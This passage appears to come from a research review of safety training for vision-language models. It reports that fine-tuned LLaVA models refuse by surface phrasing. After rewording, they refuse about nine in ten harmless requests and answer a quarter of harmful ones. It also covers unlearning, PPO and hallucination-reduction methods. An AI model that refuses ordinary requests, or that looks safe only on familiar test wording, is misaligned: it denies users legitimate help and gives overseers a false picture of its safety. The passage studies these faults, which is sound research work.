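A model can pass a safety test by recognising how harmful requests are usually phrased. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found this in LLaVA-1.5 after supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, a safety dataset with about 2,000 training images. Some phrasings in VLGuard occur mostly with ordinary answers and others only with refusals, so the model had partly learned to refuse certain phrasings, whether or not the request was harmful.

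Chen and colleagues made small changes to the wording of test questions that left their meaning intact. They also tried two remedies based on unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model instead of teaching it when to refuse. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard:

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered after rewording | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused after rewording |
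|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 74.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SFT, mixed with general training data | 0.2 | 24.7 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| SFT, as a final stage | 0.2 | 25.3 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The fine-tuned models looked almost perfectly safe with the original wording, but when the wording changed, they answered about a quarter of the harmful requests and refused nine in ten harmless ones. The first figure may be somewhat too high because the judge counted any relevant answer to a harmful request as unsafe, even a cautious one.

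Negative preference optimisation (NPO) resembles DPO with only a rejected side. It lowers the probability that the model gives to harmful data compared with a reference model, and has no chosen answer to raise. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. It pushes the vectors for harmful material towards a random vector u, scaled by a constant c:

loss = average of ‖ vector for harmful input − c · u ‖²

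Both methods also train on ordinary examples to preserve the model's other abilities. Neither needs a refusal as the correct answer, so the model has less opportunity to link refusals with particular phrasings.

Unlearning made the models much less sensitive to wording, but the RMU model gave irrelevant answers to 94% of VLGuard's harmful requests and refused only 5%. It seldom refuses anything, so its low refusal rate on harmless requests is weak evidence that it still works. Its accuracy on VQAv2 is better evidence, since it fell only from 78.5% to 77.0%. However, an irrelevant answer is less clear to the person asking than a refusal.

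Training on preference pairs does not avoid the fault. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with PPO on 30,000 SPA-VL pairs. A single change of wording raised the share of harmful requests it answered from about 12% to nearly 30%. The over-refusal in the dog example was not an isolated case either. Before rewording, the trained model refused about 39% of SPA-VL's harmless questions, compared with 14.7% for the original model. After rewording, it refused about 79%.

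This is partly explained by the fact that both answers in a pair respond to the same question. The model can learn from the pair that refusing is better there, but not which feature of the question makes it better. If a phrasing often appears with a chosen refusal, the model can treat that phrasing as a cue to refuse. Training data could counter this by using SymMPO's design to ask the same question about a harmful and a harmless image, with refusal chosen for the harmful image and rejected for the harmless one.

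### Does training against hallucination help?

Preference optimisation could plausibly make multimodal models somewhat safer. A model that reads images more accurately may be better at recognising a weapon, or a harmful request written in a picture, which it must do before it can refuse. In areas such as medicine, making fewer false statements is itself a safety gain.

Training a model to recognise things more accurately does not necessarily teach it to refuse harmful requests. The model may describe a dangerous object more correctly and give better instructions for using it. In most preference pairs meant to reduce hallucination, both responses answer the question and the more accurate one is preferred, so the model gets little practice in deciding when not to answer.

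Yu and colleagues write in their survey that algorithms developed to reduce hallucination also improve safety. However, the survey includes methods such as MM-RLHF, whose training data contains safety examples, so any safety improvement from these methods is not a side effect of better grounding.

Ji and colleagues provide a more direct test, because their comparison includes RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF, two methods designed to reduce hallucination. The table gives safety win rates against the model without this training, where 0.5 again means no change:

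| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B with RLHF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B with LLaVA-RLHF | Qwen2-VL-7B with RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SPA-VL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| VLGuard | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| VLSBench | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

On LLaVA-1.5, each method improved safety on two benchmarks and reduced it on three. On Qwen2-VL, RLHF-V had a win rate below 0.5 on all five. Some of the differences are too small to be informative, and a win rate doesn't measure how many answers were harmful. Still, the results show no sign of a general safety benefit, whereas Safe RLHF-V, which trains on safety judgements, made both models safer on all five.

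Accuracy and safety can also be trained together. In *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) add a learned vector to the VLM's internal activations and leave its weights unchanged. They tune the vector with PPO, rewarding both low toxicity and agreement between the text and the image. They report better resistance to jailbreaks than an earlier steering method, with strong performance on ordinary tasks. Because toxicity is part of the reward, this result also can't show that better grounding alone makes a model safer.
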